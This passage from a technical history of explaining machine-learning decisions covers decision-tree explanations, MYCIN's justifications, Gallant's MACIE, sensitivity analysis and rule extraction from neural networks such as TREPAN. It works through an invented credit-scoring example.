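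Removing the extra conditions leaves "no savings and a recent missed payment", the explanation that the bank gave. Izza and colleagues did this for a whole Interpretable AI tree in 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to learn one, so there is little excuse for giving people the raw path. Finding the shortest possible reason can be much harder, and for many other kinds of model even finding one minimal reason is hard.

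The path shows what the program did, test by test, and the shortened explanation loses some of that detail. A programmer looking for a mistake in the tree may need it, but the applicant cares about which facts made the difference.

### Rules that hold for every recorded case

Some models are too complicated for anyone to prove that a reason is sufficient. In *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019) ask for something weaker but still useful, which is that no other customer's case contradicts the explanation. A bank would fail this requirement if it told someone that it refused them credit because their credit history was no longer than ten years, when it had granted credit to somebody else with a history just as short.

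They require a rule that explains one case to apply to that case and to be simple enough to understand. The rule must also be globally consistent, which means that the model gave the same answer in every recorded case the rule covers.

Their program starts with the recorded people who got the opposite answer. A condition set at the explained person's own value, such as "credit history no longer than this person's", excludes some of them. The program looks for the smallest set of such conditions that together exclude them all. It then loosens the thresholds as far as it can while still excluding all of those people, so that the rule covers more people.

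*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) gives the example of an applicant whom the model predicted to be a high risk. The rule for this applicant had two conditions: an outside risk estimate below 63 and a figure above 73 for the share of available revolving credit in use. The model predicted a high risk for all 700 people in the records who met both conditions.

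Rudin and Shaposhnik tested the method on 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, using eight kinds of model. Their rules for continuous data had 2.14 conditions on average, and 95 percent had three or fewer. The program found each rule in less than 30 seconds. The average rule covered 1,020 past cases, but one in ten covered 29 or fewer. *Explaining with Greater Support* points out that globally consistent rules can be difficult to find.

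A rule of this kind is attractive to a bank because it is easy to state and check. But it is weaker than a sufficient reason, because it covers only the recorded cases. Suppose the five-input unit had by chance refused everyone in the bank's records who had no phone contract. "No phone contract" would then be a globally consistent rule for refusal, although the phone contract has weight 0 and never affects a decision. The unit might still approve the next applicant without a phone contract.

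Rudin and Shaposhnik call their rules "summary-explanations" because a rule can be true of the past cases whether or not the model uses the features in it. The rules may also fail on new cases. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) reports that rules from one of their algorithms often fail global consistency. The algorithm guarantees consistency on the cases it receives, so the failures must come from other cases. An applicant can rely on such a rule to learn that others like them got the same answer, but not to learn what to change.

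### Using a readable model from the start

This work is easier, and its results more certain, when the model is readable. That is a large part of the argument for using readable models for important decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. An explanation constructed afterwards may not match what the model did. Chen and colleagues describe a credit agency's notices that list a customer's low use of credit as a strength and having fewer than five accounts as a risk. The customer can't tell whether to open more accounts, because neither notice shows how the score works. With a readable score, the customer could look up both effects and compare them.

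The argument is strongest where a readable model is as accurate as an unreadable one, and this seems to be true for credit. In Rudin and Shaposhnik's tests, logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability, had an average accuracy of 72.6 percent. AdaBoost, which combines many small models, was the best of the other methods and had the same average, so none of the unreadable models was more accurate than logistic regression. A single decision tree reached 71.1 percent.

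The usual reply is that understandable models do worse on other tasks. On Craven's protein-coding data, the networks were right 94.1 percent of the time and C4.5's decision trees 90.4 percent, so the trees made about 60 percent more mistakes, even with 153 tests each. Those figures are thirty years old, and Craven picked tasks on which networks did well. But keeping a model small enough to read can still limit its accuracy. When Izza and colleagues restricted trees to six tests per path, the tree for recognising letters of the alphabet was right only 58 percent of the time. Such a tree has at most 64 leaves for 26 letters, which leaves few for the different ways of printing each letter.

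The kind of features matters at least as much. Credit records contain quantities that people chose for their meaning, such as the length of a credit history. The features of a photograph are pixels, and no short list of conditions on single pixels will recognise a face. People still use neural networks for such work, which is indirect evidence that readable models can't yet replace them. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey of attempts to understand networks from the inside would be much less useful if a small decision tree could do the same work as a network.

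Neither side is right about every task, but anyone with a table of meaningful features can easily check which side is right about theirs. They can train a readable model and an unreadable one on the same data and compare their mistakes on held-out cases. If the readable model does as well, it is the better choice, because people can read the reasons for every decision directly from it. If the gap is like the one on Craven's DNA data, where the tree made 37 more mistakes per thousand cases, whoever is responsible has to decide whether exact explanations are worth the extra mistakes.

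## Justifying one conclusion of an expert system or a neural network, 1970s to 1993

When a readable model isn't accurate enough for a task, the reasons for a decision have to come from a model that nobody can read. The first procedures for this grew out of expert systems, programs that give specialist advice, usually by applying IF-THEN rules that experts helped to write. In the 1970s, such programs could justify a conclusion by displaying the rules used to reach it. In the 1980s, Stephen Gallant replaced the rules with a neural network, but the program still used rules to justify its conclusions.

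### MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW

MYCIN, an expert system of the 1970s, helped doctors identify the bacteria behind an infection and choose drugs. It worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked up the rules that could settle the goal and tried to establish their conditions, either by applying further rules or by asking the doctor. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the record MYCIN used to produce its justifications. The record listed every goal, every rule MYCIN tried for that goal, and whether the rule succeeded.

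In one example, MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has established: the organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result of a staining test) and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). Then it displays the rule it is trying to apply. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", 0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

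Typing WHY again moves up to the next goal and explains that the category matters because it helps determine the organism's identity. HOW moves down, to the source of a fact. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, it cites Rule 027. For the gram stain, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question.

Doctors can also use the record to find out why MYCIN did not take a step. In another consultation, which Clancey reproduces in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a doctor asks whether the program considered steroids. It replies that one of its rules could have used this information, but that it had already concluded the patient was not receiving any steroids. It had deduced this from the doctor's statement that the patient was not a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection). A doctor who knew that the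 patient was taking steroids could see which answer had led to the mistake.

MYCIN could also answer general questions, such as how it decides that an organism might be streptococcus. To answer these, it searched for rules with the relevant conclusion, without reference to any patient. It could therefore explain both single decisions and the whole model, and both were easy to explain because the rules were already readable. Programmers had built the rules from a library of 60 components, each with an English template, so the program could translate a new rule into English without anyone writing an explanation for it.

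A rule that MYCIN cited was usually not a sufficient reason for its conclusion, though. It typically added some evidence for that conclusion, and other rules could add evidence for a different one. Rule 027 gave 0.8 for "facultative" and 0.2 for "anaerobic", and MYCIN accepted the first. To justify such a conclusion fully, the program had to show everything that bore on it, as HOW did in this case.

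### Clancey's criticism

Scott and colleagues say that printing a rule can explain a program's action if the rule adequately shows why the program took it. Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, later concluded that the rules often did not show this. GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, led him to this conclusion. He was surprised by how little the explanations could help a student.

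One of MYCIN's rules is that a patient under 8 should not receive tetracycline, an antibiotic, because the drug collects in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. Nobody had recorded this reason in the system, so MYCIN could cite the rule but couldn't justify it. A doctor who has only the rule can't judge whether treating an infection that no other drug will cure is worth the risk of discoloured teeth.

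Clancey reports that physicians, too, very often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct.

The order of MYCIN's questions was also hard to justify. When several rules could settle a goal, the program tried them in the order people had entered them. So the true answer to "Why did you ask about alcoholism before steroids?" might be that one rule had been entered before the other, and a student would learn nothing about diagnosis from that.

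Clancey's criticism is right, but it concerns whether MYCIN's rules were good. The rules MYCIN cited still correctly explained how it had reached its conclusion, which was enough for a doctor checking whether it had used the right facts about a patient. A doctor deciding whether to follow the advice also needed the medical reasons for the rules. Clancey proposed storing those reasons with the rules, which is possible only if somebody knows them. When a program learns a rule from examples, there may be nobody who knows the reasons for it.

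### Drawing a conclusion from incomplete information

Gallant's program MACIE (Matrix Controlled Inference Engine) justified its conclusions with IF-THEN rules, although its knowledge base contained none. Gallant (1987) calls this "amusing" in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*. The knowledge base was a neural network, stored as a table of whole-number weights. Gallant used a network because extracting rules from experts was slow and expensive, whereas a learning algorithm could set the weights from examples.

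An adviser often has to start without all the facts. Gallant's patent, *Matrix controlled expert system producible from examples* (1988), explains how the program copes. Each input has the value +1 if it is true, −1 if it is false and 0 if nobody has supplied it yet. For each possible conclusion, the program calculates two quantities:

K = the constant + the sum of (weight × value) over the known inputs

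U = the sum of the sizes of the weights of the unknown inputs, ignoring their signs

The unknown inputs can raise or lower the total by at most U. If the absolute value of K is greater than U, they cannot change the total's sign, so the program marks the conclusion true if K is positive and false if K is negative.

The patent's example uses an invented disease, inflamed plethorus. Fever has a weight of 2, being overweight −2 and a high white cell count 2. A patient has a fever and is not overweight, so K = 2·1 + (−2)·(−1) = 4. The white cell count is unknown, so U = 2. The total must be at least 2, so the program concludes that the patient has the disease without waiting for the blood test.

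If K does not determine the result, the program asks for the unknown input with the largest weight and tries again. Developers could also assign a cost to each input so that the program would ask for lower-cost inputs first.

The same method works for the bank's five-input unit once the weights are converted for inputs of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. They become 3 for income, 2 for the repayment record, 2 for savings, 0 for the phone contract and −2 for a missed payment, with a constant of −4. These give the same totals as before. At the start K is −4 and U is 9, so the program asks about income, which has the largest weight. If the applicant has no income, K falls to −7 while U is only 6, and the bank refuses without asking anything else. If the applicant has an income, a repayment record and no missed payment, K reaches 3 and U falls to 2, so the bank can approve the request without knowing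 about savings.

### Turning the conclusion into a rule

The patent doesn't describe how MACIE composed its IF-THEN rules, but the program's test for stopping early is enough to build such rules. Suppose the program has all five facts about an applicant and has approved the request. It can look for a few facts that would have been enough for approval even if the others were unknown. Only facts that pushed the total towards approval can help, and it makes sense to start with those that have the largest weights.

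For the applicant with an income, a repayment record and a phone contract, but no savings and no missed payment, three facts pushed towards approval:

| Facts kept so far | Constant plus kept facts | Most that the other inputs could subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | −1 | 6 |
| Steady income, repayment record | 1 | 4 |
| Steady income, repayment record, no missed payment | 3 | 2 |

In the last row, the kept facts outweigh the others whatever values the others take, so the search ends. The justification is "IF steady income AND long repayment record AND no missed payment THEN approve", which is one of the unit's three rules. The program found it from the weights and a single applicant, without working out the other two rules.

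When the network is a single unit, starting with the heaviest fact produces a shortest sufficient reason. The last fact the program adds is the lightest, and the facts were not sufficient without it. Removing a heavier fact instead would leave no more weight, so the reason is minimal. No other reason can have fewer conditions, because no smaller set of facts could weigh more than the set the program had before adding the last one. Finding a shortest sufficient reason for a single unit therefore takes little more than sorting the weights.

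This also avoids the credit tree's absurd result, where the path listed a missing repayment record among the reasons for an approval. The missing record counted against approval, so the justification can't include it.

The program needs a way to break ties between facts with equal weights. An applicant who satisfies all three of the unit's rules would see only one of them.

### Choosing among several conclusions

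Diagnosis usually means choosing one of several possibilities. In Gallant's 1987 version, the program chooses the conclusion with the highest sum instead of comparing each sum with zero. Gallant gives an example with three possible conclusions, G1 to G3, and three inputs, V1 to V3. V2 is true, and the values of V1 and V3 are unknown.

| Conclusion | Constant | Weight of V1 | Weight of V2 | Weight of V3 | Sum so far |
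|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

G3 leads G2 by 7. An unknown input can change that lead by at most the difference between its weights for the two conclusions. That difference is 1 for V1 (3 against 2) and 1 for V3 (−4 against −5), so the lead can shrink by at most 2, and the program rules out G2. It could not have ruled out G2 from G2's sum alone, because V1 and V3 could raise that sum from −3 to 4.

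G3 leads G1 by only 3, and their weights for V3 differ by 9, so the program requests the value of V3. If V3 is true, the sums become 6 for G1 and 0 for G3, and if it is false, they become −4 and 8. V1 can change the gap by only 1 in either case, so the program does not need its value.

The same comparisons produce a justification for each outcome. If V3 is true, G1 wins whatever V1 and V2 are, so the rule is "IF V3 THEN G1", even though the program had the value of V2 from the start. If V3 is false, G3 is certain to beat G2 only because V2 is true, so the rule is "IF V2 AND NOT V3 THEN G3".

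Gallant's larger example shows that Clancey's criticism also applies to these rules. An imaginary lemonade factory makes its own water and power from hydrogen and oxygen, and eight unreliable gauges monitor the process. Gallant assumed a hydrogen fault in 1 inspection out of 50, but treated detecting it as 20 times as important as recognising normal operation. The network therefore learned from a set in which 20 of every 78 examples were hydrogen faults. A justification for reporting a hydrogen fault would list gauge readings but leave out this weighting, which affects how readily the network reports one. Gallant points out that if the importance were high enough, the system should always report a hydrogen fault, even when every reading is normal. MYCIN's certainty numbers had a similar problem because, according to Clancey, they reflected both how likely a diagnosis was and how important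 it was to consider it.

### A justification from the sarcophagus data

Gallant's 1993 book on neural networks and expert systems includes invented data about diseases of the "sarcophagus", with six symptoms, two diseases and three treatments. *An Efficient Hybrid Rule Based Inference Engine with Explanation Capability*, by Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas, uses these data for a later system whose units are called neurules. A neurule looks like an ordinary rule but has a weight on each condition, and the program evaluates it as a threshold unit. The weights and justifications below come from this later system, not from MACIE.

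Their unit for a disease named Supercilliosis has a constant of −0.4 and weights of 3.6 for hair loss, 3.6 for swollen feet and −0.8 for red ears. A patient has hair loss (+1) but neither of the other symptoms (−1 each). The sum is −0.4 + 3.6 − 3.6 + 0.8 = 0.4, so the program diagnoses the disease. It then drops the facts that counted against the diagnosis, and the weakest helpful facts if the rest are enough to support it. It prints the rule that if the patient has hair loss and does not have red ears, the disease is Supercilliosis.

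The rule is valid because the constant and these two facts add up to 4.0, and swollen feet can subtract at most 3.6. But a doctor would probably want to know that one of the two main signs was absent and that the diagnosis only just succeeded. A sufficient reason leaves out opposing evidence because it could not change the answer, but that evidence may still matter to someone deciding how far to trust a diagnosis.

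Another of the printed justifications is a rule for recommending the drug Placibin if the patient has Supercilliosis and is allergic to Placibin. The allergy condition is apparently a misprint, since the patient in the example had no allergy. The weights confirm this, because the constant and the two facts add up to −2.2 + 5.4 + 4.6 = 7.8 without the allergy and −2.2 − 5.4 + 4.6 = −3.0 with it. The only other input has weight 1.8, so the unit would never recommend the drug for this patient if the allergy were present. Anyone who has the weights can check such a justification with one line of arithmetic.

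Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas also compared their system with MACIE's method on 56 cases from the same data. Their system needed 202 symptoms in all, and MACIE's method needed 231, out of a possible 336. They report that MACIE's method also produced more rules for the same conclusion, because its network had extra units between the inputs and the outputs. They assume that more rules confuse users, but did not test this on anybody.

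### Networks with hidden units

Units between the inputs and the outputs are easy to use in a justification if people have named them. In the sarcophagus data, a treatment depends partly on the disease, so the program can justify the treatment by citing the disease and then justify the disease by citing symptoms, much as MYCIN's HOW did. The hidden units of an ordinary trained network have no such names. A rule that mentions "hidden unit 7" would not help a doctor, so the justification has to link the inputs directly to the answer.

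Craven describes a test that Gallant developed for such rules. The program fixes the inputs that appear in a candidate rule and lets every other input take any value it could have. For each hidden unit, it then calculates the lowest and highest output that these inputs allow, and it uses those ranges as the possible inputs of the next layer. This eventually gives a range for the final output, and the program accepts the rule if the whole range falls on the same side of the threshold.

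The test never accepts a false rule, because the true output always lies within the calculated range. But the test treats the hidden units as if they varied independently, although they share the same inputs. This can make the range so wide that the test rejects a true rule.

A very small network shows the effect. Suppose one hidden unit is on when an applicant has savings and a phone contract, and another is on when an applicant has savings and no phone contract. The output is "approve" if either unit is on. This network approves everybody with savings and nobody else, so "savings" is a sufficient reason for approval. To test this reason, the program fixes savings as true and lets the phone contract vary. Each hidden unit could then be on or off. The program passes both ranges forward and allows for both units being off, which would mean refusal. That can't happen, because every applicant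 either has a phone contract or doesn't, but the test still rejects "savings" as a rule. It accepts only the longer rules, "savings and a phone contract" for applicants who have a contract and "savings and no phone contract" for those who don't.

The longer rule is true, but an applicant who read it would think the phone contract had mattered. Unneeded conditions on a path through a decision tree are the same fault, but this one is harder to fix because the program can't remove the extra condition without a better test. Sebastian Thrun's 1995 extension, which also passes ranges backwards through the network, confirms more of the true rules but still treats the units within a layer as independent.

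Gallant used the test to search for rules describing the whole network, and kept the search manageable by considering only short rules. Explaining a single decision takes far less searching. With 20 true-or-false inputs there are about 3.5 billion possible rules, since each input can appear as true, appear as false or be absent. Only about a million of them apply to any one applicant. A program that starts with all 20 of the applicant's facts and tries to drop them one at a time needs 20 tests.

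### Changing one input at a time

A simpler approach, called sensitivity analysis, is to change an input and see how the output changes. *Neural Nets Tell Why* (1991) presents it as a way to learn how the inputs affect a network's current output when the network's numerical weights make a rule hard to obtain.

Craven describes a version that Goh published in 1993. The program moves one feature of a training example through its possible values in fixed steps, keeping the other features constant. At each step it records how much the output changes, ignoring the direction. It repeats this for all the training examples and plots the average effect against the feature's value. The method needs no access to the weights, so it works on a network of any size.

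Goh's averages describe the network's behaviour over the training examples, and they can be a poor account of any single decision. Across all 32 possible applicants to the bank, changing only the income changes the decision in half the cases. Changing only the repayment record, the savings or the missed payment changes it in a quarter of cases each, and changing only the phone contract never does. These figures are correct for the unit as a whole, but for somebody with no income, changing the savings or the repayment record never turns a refusal into an approval. Because the method ignores direction, the figures also don't show that a missed payment counts against the applicant while savings count in favour.

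Without the averaging, the method explains a single decision. For the applicant approved with an income and a repayment record but no savings, changing the income, the repayment record or the missed payment would reverse the decision, and changing either of the other facts would not. This matches the rule. If the applicant also has savings, only changing the income reverses the decision, because savings and the repayment record can substitute for each other. The result no longer matches the rule, since income alone does not secure approval. The method fails more completely for an applicant with no income, repayment record, savings or missed payment, whose score is −9. No single change is enough to win approval, so every fact appears irrelevant, although the lack of income guarantees refusal. Recording changes in the score instead of the decision would at least show that income has the largest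 effect. Later gradient methods do roughly this by calculating how fast the output changes with each input.

According to Craven, the main difficulty of sensitivity analysis is choosing which of the many possible inputs to measure at and which changes to try. When explaining a single decision, the input is given, but the changes still have to be chosen. Changing one feature at a time is natural for credit records but works badly for images. In 1993 Pomerleau and Touretzky studied a network that steered a vehicle using road images of 960 pixels. Instead of changing individual pixels, they varied two meaningful quantities, the road's position and orientation in the image, and measured how a hidden unit responded.

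## Describing a whole neural network with rules, 1988 to 1996 and after

With a readable description of a whole network, someone can explain any of its decisions by finding the part that applies, as the bank's clerk did with a tree or a list of rules. From 1988, researchers tried to extract such descriptions from trained networks, since one set of rules could serve every future patient or applicant. But many of the methods didn't work on large networks, and the rules usually matched the network's decisions on most inputs but not all.

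### Searching through possible rules

The earliest methods treated extraction as a search. Each candidate rule is a list of conditions joined by "and". A rule can require a true-or-false feature to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so n features give 3ⁿ candidates, which is 243 for the five-input unit and about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs. The search starts with the rule that has no conditions, which covers every input, and adds conditions. It continues until it has found all the rules that are true of the network and would become false if any condition were removed. The five-input unit has three such rules for a positive answer.

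Limiting the number of conditions makes the search much smaller. A rule with exactly i conditions uses i of the n features and one of two values for each, so there are C(n, i)·2ⁱ such rules. With 20 features and at most three conditions, that leaves 1 + 40 + 760 + 9,120 = 9,921 candidates. But if all the network's true rules have four or more conditions, the search will find none of them.

Saito and Nakano published one of the first such methods in 1988, for medical diagnosis. They limited the number of conditions in a rule and skipped combinations of values that never occurred together in the training examples. According to Craven, their program tested a candidate rule by running the network twice. It first set the inputs that the rule required to be true to 1 and all the others to 0. For the second run, it also switched on the inputs that the rule required to be false. It accepted the rule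 if the answer was positive the first time and negative the second.

Two runs can't show that a rule holds for every input it covers. Suppose the bank's unit had a sixth input for a recent bankruptcy, also with weight −4, and the search allowed only one "not" condition. To test "income and repayment record and no missed payment", the program switches on income and the repayment record, which gives 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, an approval. Adding the missed payment gives −3, a refusal, so the program accepts the rule. But an applicant who fits the rule and recently went bankrupt also scores −3 and is refused. The program missed this because it left the bankruptcy input at 0 in both runs.

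Thrun's validity interval analysis (1995) confirms some of the true rules that Gallant's range test rejects, because it also works backwards from the output. In the small network that Gallant's test failed on, one hidden unit is on for savers with a phone contract, another is on for savers without one, and either is enough for approval. To test whether savings guarantee approval, the analysis assumes that an applicant has savings and is refused. A refusal requires both hidden units to be off. For a saver, the first is off only without a phone contract, and the second only with one. No applicant can meet both conditions, so the rule is true. For larger networks, Thrun's program calculates ranges of values by linear programming, which finds the highest and lowest values that a set of linear constraints allows.

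For continuous features, Thrun's search starts from a single training example. In Craven's illustration, one feature of the example has the value 0.5. The program widens this to a range from 0.3 to 0.5, tests the wider rule against the network, and keeps widening while the test succeeds. Every rule therefore begins as an explanation of one decision, and someone who wanted to explain only that decision could stop there. To describe the whole network, the program has to repeat the search from other examples, and inputs that no rule covers become harder to find as the rules accumulate.

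### One unit at a time

Fu (1991) and others made the search easier by extracting rules for each unit separately. In a single unit, each input can only push the sum one way. In the bank example, savings can only help an applicant and a missed payment can only hurt, so a rule for approval never needs the condition "no savings" or "a missed payment". Each feature is then either left out of a rule or used in its helpful form, which reduces the 243 candidates for the five-input unit to 2⁵ = 32. The program can also use the sizes of the weights to skip candidates. Income has the largest weight, so if income alone doesn't guarantee approval, the program can skip every other rule with one condition.

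This search still doubles with each additional input. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, also complain that it tends to produce repetitive rules that are hard to interpret. Their alternative looks for rules of the form "at least m of these n conditions are true", known as m-of-n rules. It has six steps:

1. Group the inputs of each unit that have similar weights.
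2. Give every input in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove groups that can't affect whether the unit is on.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the constants.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weights and a threshold.
6. Where possible, replace the weights with a simple count.

In their example, a unit has seven inputs, A to G, and is on if the weighted sum exceeds 10.9. After the first two steps, A, C and F have weight 6.1 and the other four have weight 1.1. One input of weight 6.1 plus all four of weight 1.1 gives only 10.5, while two inputs of weight 6.1 give 12.2. The four inputs of weight 1.1 therefore never change whether the unit is on, and the rule is "at least 2 of A, C and F".

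The bank's unit also becomes simpler in this form. It approves an applicant who has a steady income and at least two of the following: a long repayment record, savings, and no recent missed payment. This rule is equivalent to the three earlier ones but mentions features four times instead of nine. The difference grows quickly with the number of conditions, since "at least 5 of 10" would take 252 separate rules.

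Towell and Shavlik applied the method to networks built from rules. For one task, they took rules from biology for recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. These rules classified only half the examples correctly. Towell and Shavlik converted them into a network, trained it on examples, and extracted rules from the trained network. On new examples, the extracted rules made no more mistakes than the network. This makes them useful to a biologist who wants better rules, but they can't explain the network's decision when they are right and the network is wrong.

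The method depends on that unusual starting point. The hidden units began with names, such as "minus-35" for a region of the promoter, and mostly kept their meanings during training. They were nearly always fully on or fully off. Hidden units in ordinary networks often have intermediate values and no recognisable meaning. Craven adds that a larger network yields more rules for its individual units, even if its behaviour is no more complicated.

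### The 1995 classification of methods

By the mid-1990s there were enough rule-extraction methods for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle to classify them in their *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). The systematic review *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) describes the classification's five dimensions: the form of the rules, how much of the network's interior the method uses, whether the method needs a special kind of network or training, the quality of the rules, and how much computation it takes to extract them.

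Later surveys have mostly used the second dimension, which has three categories. Decompositional methods produce rules for each hidden and output unit and then combine them, as Towell and Shavlik did. Pedagogical methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. Eclectic methods use information from inside the network but produce rules that go directly from inputs to outputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues put Thrun's method in this category. The quality of the rules covers accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Consistency is high if the rules keep making the same predictions after the network is retrained.

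El Mekkaoui and colleagues drew on recent literature to add a distinction missing from the five dimensions, between methods that explain one decision and methods that explain the whole network. Of the 81 methods they found, 78 explain the whole network and three explain single decisions.

### How TREPAN works

TREPAN ("trees parroting networks"), the main contribution of Craven's thesis, is a pedagogical method. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* gives a shorter account of it. TREPAN learns a decision tree much as C4.5 does, but it learns from the classes the network predicts instead of the true ones. Because it only has to run the network, it works on networks of any design and on other kinds of classifier.

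TREPAN first runs the network on all the training examples and records its outputs. An ordinary tree learner has only these examples, and after a few splits, few are left on each branch. TREPAN can generate more inputs and run the network on those too. In the thesis, it used at least 10,000 examples before choosing a test or labelling a leaf.

The invented examples must satisfy every condition on the path to the node where the next test will go. Within those limits, TREPAN draws each feature's value at random, in proportion to how often similar values occur in the training data. If the path includes an m-of-n test, TREPAN picks conditions from it at random until enough of them hold. Because it draws each feature separately, it can produce unlikely combinations of values. To reduce these, it re-estimates the frequencies from the training examples that reach a node when the frequencies there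 differ significantly from those higher in the tree.

To choose a test, TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the network's classes. It then tries adding conditions, either keeping the number that must hold the same or raising it by one. For example, "at least 2 of a and b" can become "at least 2 of a, b and c" or "at least 3 of a, b and c". It keeps the two best candidates at each stage and rejects any change that doesn't significantly alter how the test divides the examples.

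Most tree learners finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead expands the node with the largest value of

f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N)),

where reach(N) is the share of inputs that arrive at node N and fidelity(N) is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. The product is the share of all inputs that arrive at the node and get the wrong class there.

For example, suppose that all 32 possible applicants to the bank are equally common, and the tree's first test is "at least 3 of: income, repayment record, savings, no missed payment". The unit refuses all 22 applicants who fail this test and approves eight of the 10 who pass. If the tree refuses everyone who fails and approves everyone who passes, its fidelity is 30 out of 32, or 94 percent. The value of f is 0 for the branch that fails and 10/32 × 2/10 = 2/32 for the branch that passes, so TREPAN expands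 the branch that passes. The two wrongly classified applicants have no income, so adding a test on income makes the tree match the unit on all 32 applicants.

A node stays a leaf if a large enough sample shows that the network gives nearly all the inputs reaching it the same class. TREPAN also stops when the tree reaches a maximum size, which was 31 tests in the thesis. It then returns the tree with the highest fidelity on held-out examples, out of all those it grew along the way.

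### Results on six tasks

Craven tested TREPAN on six tasks: finding protein-coding regions of DNA, diagnosing heart disease, deciding how to stress the letters of English words, recognising promoters, diagnosing telephone faults, and predicting US House members' parties from their votes. For each task, Craven divided the data into ten parts (four for protein coding) and tested on each part after training on the rest. All figures are percentages of held-out examples.

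| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 93.1 | 90.4 | 94.1 |
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 83.2 | 74.6 | 96.0 |
| Word stress | 87.2 | 83.9 | 80.9 | 91.0 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 87.4 | 85.0 | 89.1 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3 | 63.3 | 60.7 | 89.3 |
| Party | 92.2 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 96.8 |

The trees extracted by imitating a good network were more accurate on every task than the trees C4.5 learned directly from the data, and the difference was statistically significant on four. Fidelity was considerably lower for heart disease, word stress and telephone faults when Craven had TREPAN draw all possible values with equal probability instead of drawing realistic examples.

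Whether people can read the trees is less certain. For protein coding, TREPAN's trees had 9 tests on average and C4.5's had 153, but TREPAN's tests are long. The typical tree that Craven prints has two tests. The first checks whether at least 11 of 13 conditions about three-letter DNA "words" hold, and the second whether at least 14 of another 28 do. If a classification depends on both tests, the reason for it has at least 25 conditions. For promoters, TREPAN's trees contained 105.5 references to features on average, compared with 7 in C4.5's.

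Craven also tried TREPAN on two networks that other researchers had built. One predicted daily changes in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. TREPAN's tree predicted the direction correctly on 60.6 percent of the test days, compared with 61.6 percent for the network and 52.8 percent for C4.5's tree. With only 216 test days, none of these differences was significant at the 5 percent level. The tree's fidelity to the network reached nearly 80 percent with its first split and hardly improved as TREPAN added more.

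Even so, trading on the tree's predictions would have earned about as much as trading on the network's. Craven's explanation is that the network often predicted changes close to zero, and the tree could not match every small switch between "up" and "down". Results from the other network, which controlled a lift, support this explanation. That network estimated the value of stopping at the next floor and the value of continuing, then chose the option with the higher value. Its tree made the same choice about 90 percent of the time, and they mostly disagreed when the two values were nearly equal.

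### Explaining one decision with the extracted tree

The promoter tree has a fidelity of 89.1 percent, so in about 11 of every 100 cases it gives reasons for a class the network did not choose. If the lift network is typical, many of these will be borderline cases for the network. Failing on borderline cases is a serious fault when explaining credit decisions, because an applicant who was only just refused has good reason to ask why. The one-test tree for the bank has this fault. It differs from the unit only on applicants who have everything except an income, and their score of −1 is the narrowest refusal possible.

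The tree may also explain decisions about unusual people poorly, because f gives little weight to rare cases. A leaf that 1 percent of inputs reach, and that gets half of them wrong, has a value of 0.005. A leaf that 30 percent reach, and that gets 5 percent of them wrong, has a value of 0.015, so TREPAN expands it first. This order makes sense for describing the whole network, but it doesn't help a person in the rare group.

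These failures are easy to detect because the hospital or bank still has the network. It can run both models on the case and use the tree's explanation only if they agree, which takes almost no extra work. *ReasonX* (2026) also keeps the original model attached to the extracted tree, so that it can calculate the fidelity of the rules it gives. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) similarly advises developers to flag the regions where a whole-model surrogate is unreliable.

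The check still leaves 11 people in 100 without an explanation. The bank could explain the decisions about them with another method that works on single cases. But if that method is reliable enough for the difficult cases, the bank might as well use it for everyone and keep the tree for describing the model as a whole.

The tree and the network may agree on the class but use different features to reach it. A tree that learns only from the bank's records can make the same mistake as a globally consistent rule. If everyone in the records with a steady income, and nobody else, had a phone contract, the tree could predict refusals from the lack of a phone contract and still have perfect fidelity on those records. TREPAN has some protection against this mistake because it draws features separately. It would generate applicants with an income and no phone contract, and the unit's outputs for them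 would show that the decision depends on income.

One of Craven's heart trees raises the same doubt. Its first test classifies patients as healthy if at least 4 of 10 conditions hold. Most of the conditions are unsurprising, such as a normal exercise test or no angina during exercise, but one is a fasting blood sugar above 120, which few doctors would consider a sign of health. The network may have learned this from some peculiarity of the 303 patients, or TREPAN may have added it because it happened to separate the examples well, and high fidelity doesn't show which explanation is right. If the tree's classification of a patient depends on this condition, a doctor could change the blood sugar value in the input, run the network again and see whether its answer changes too.

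### Rule extraction after TREPAN

El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that work on rule extraction declined after the 1990s, possibly because interest in neural networks also fell, and revived in recent years. Size was a problem throughout, because the time needed to search through rules grows exponentially with the number of features, and the number of rules for individual units grows with the number of units. Methods like TREPAN, which produce a decision tree, avoid both problems, but a small tree can't reproduce a complicated model exactly.

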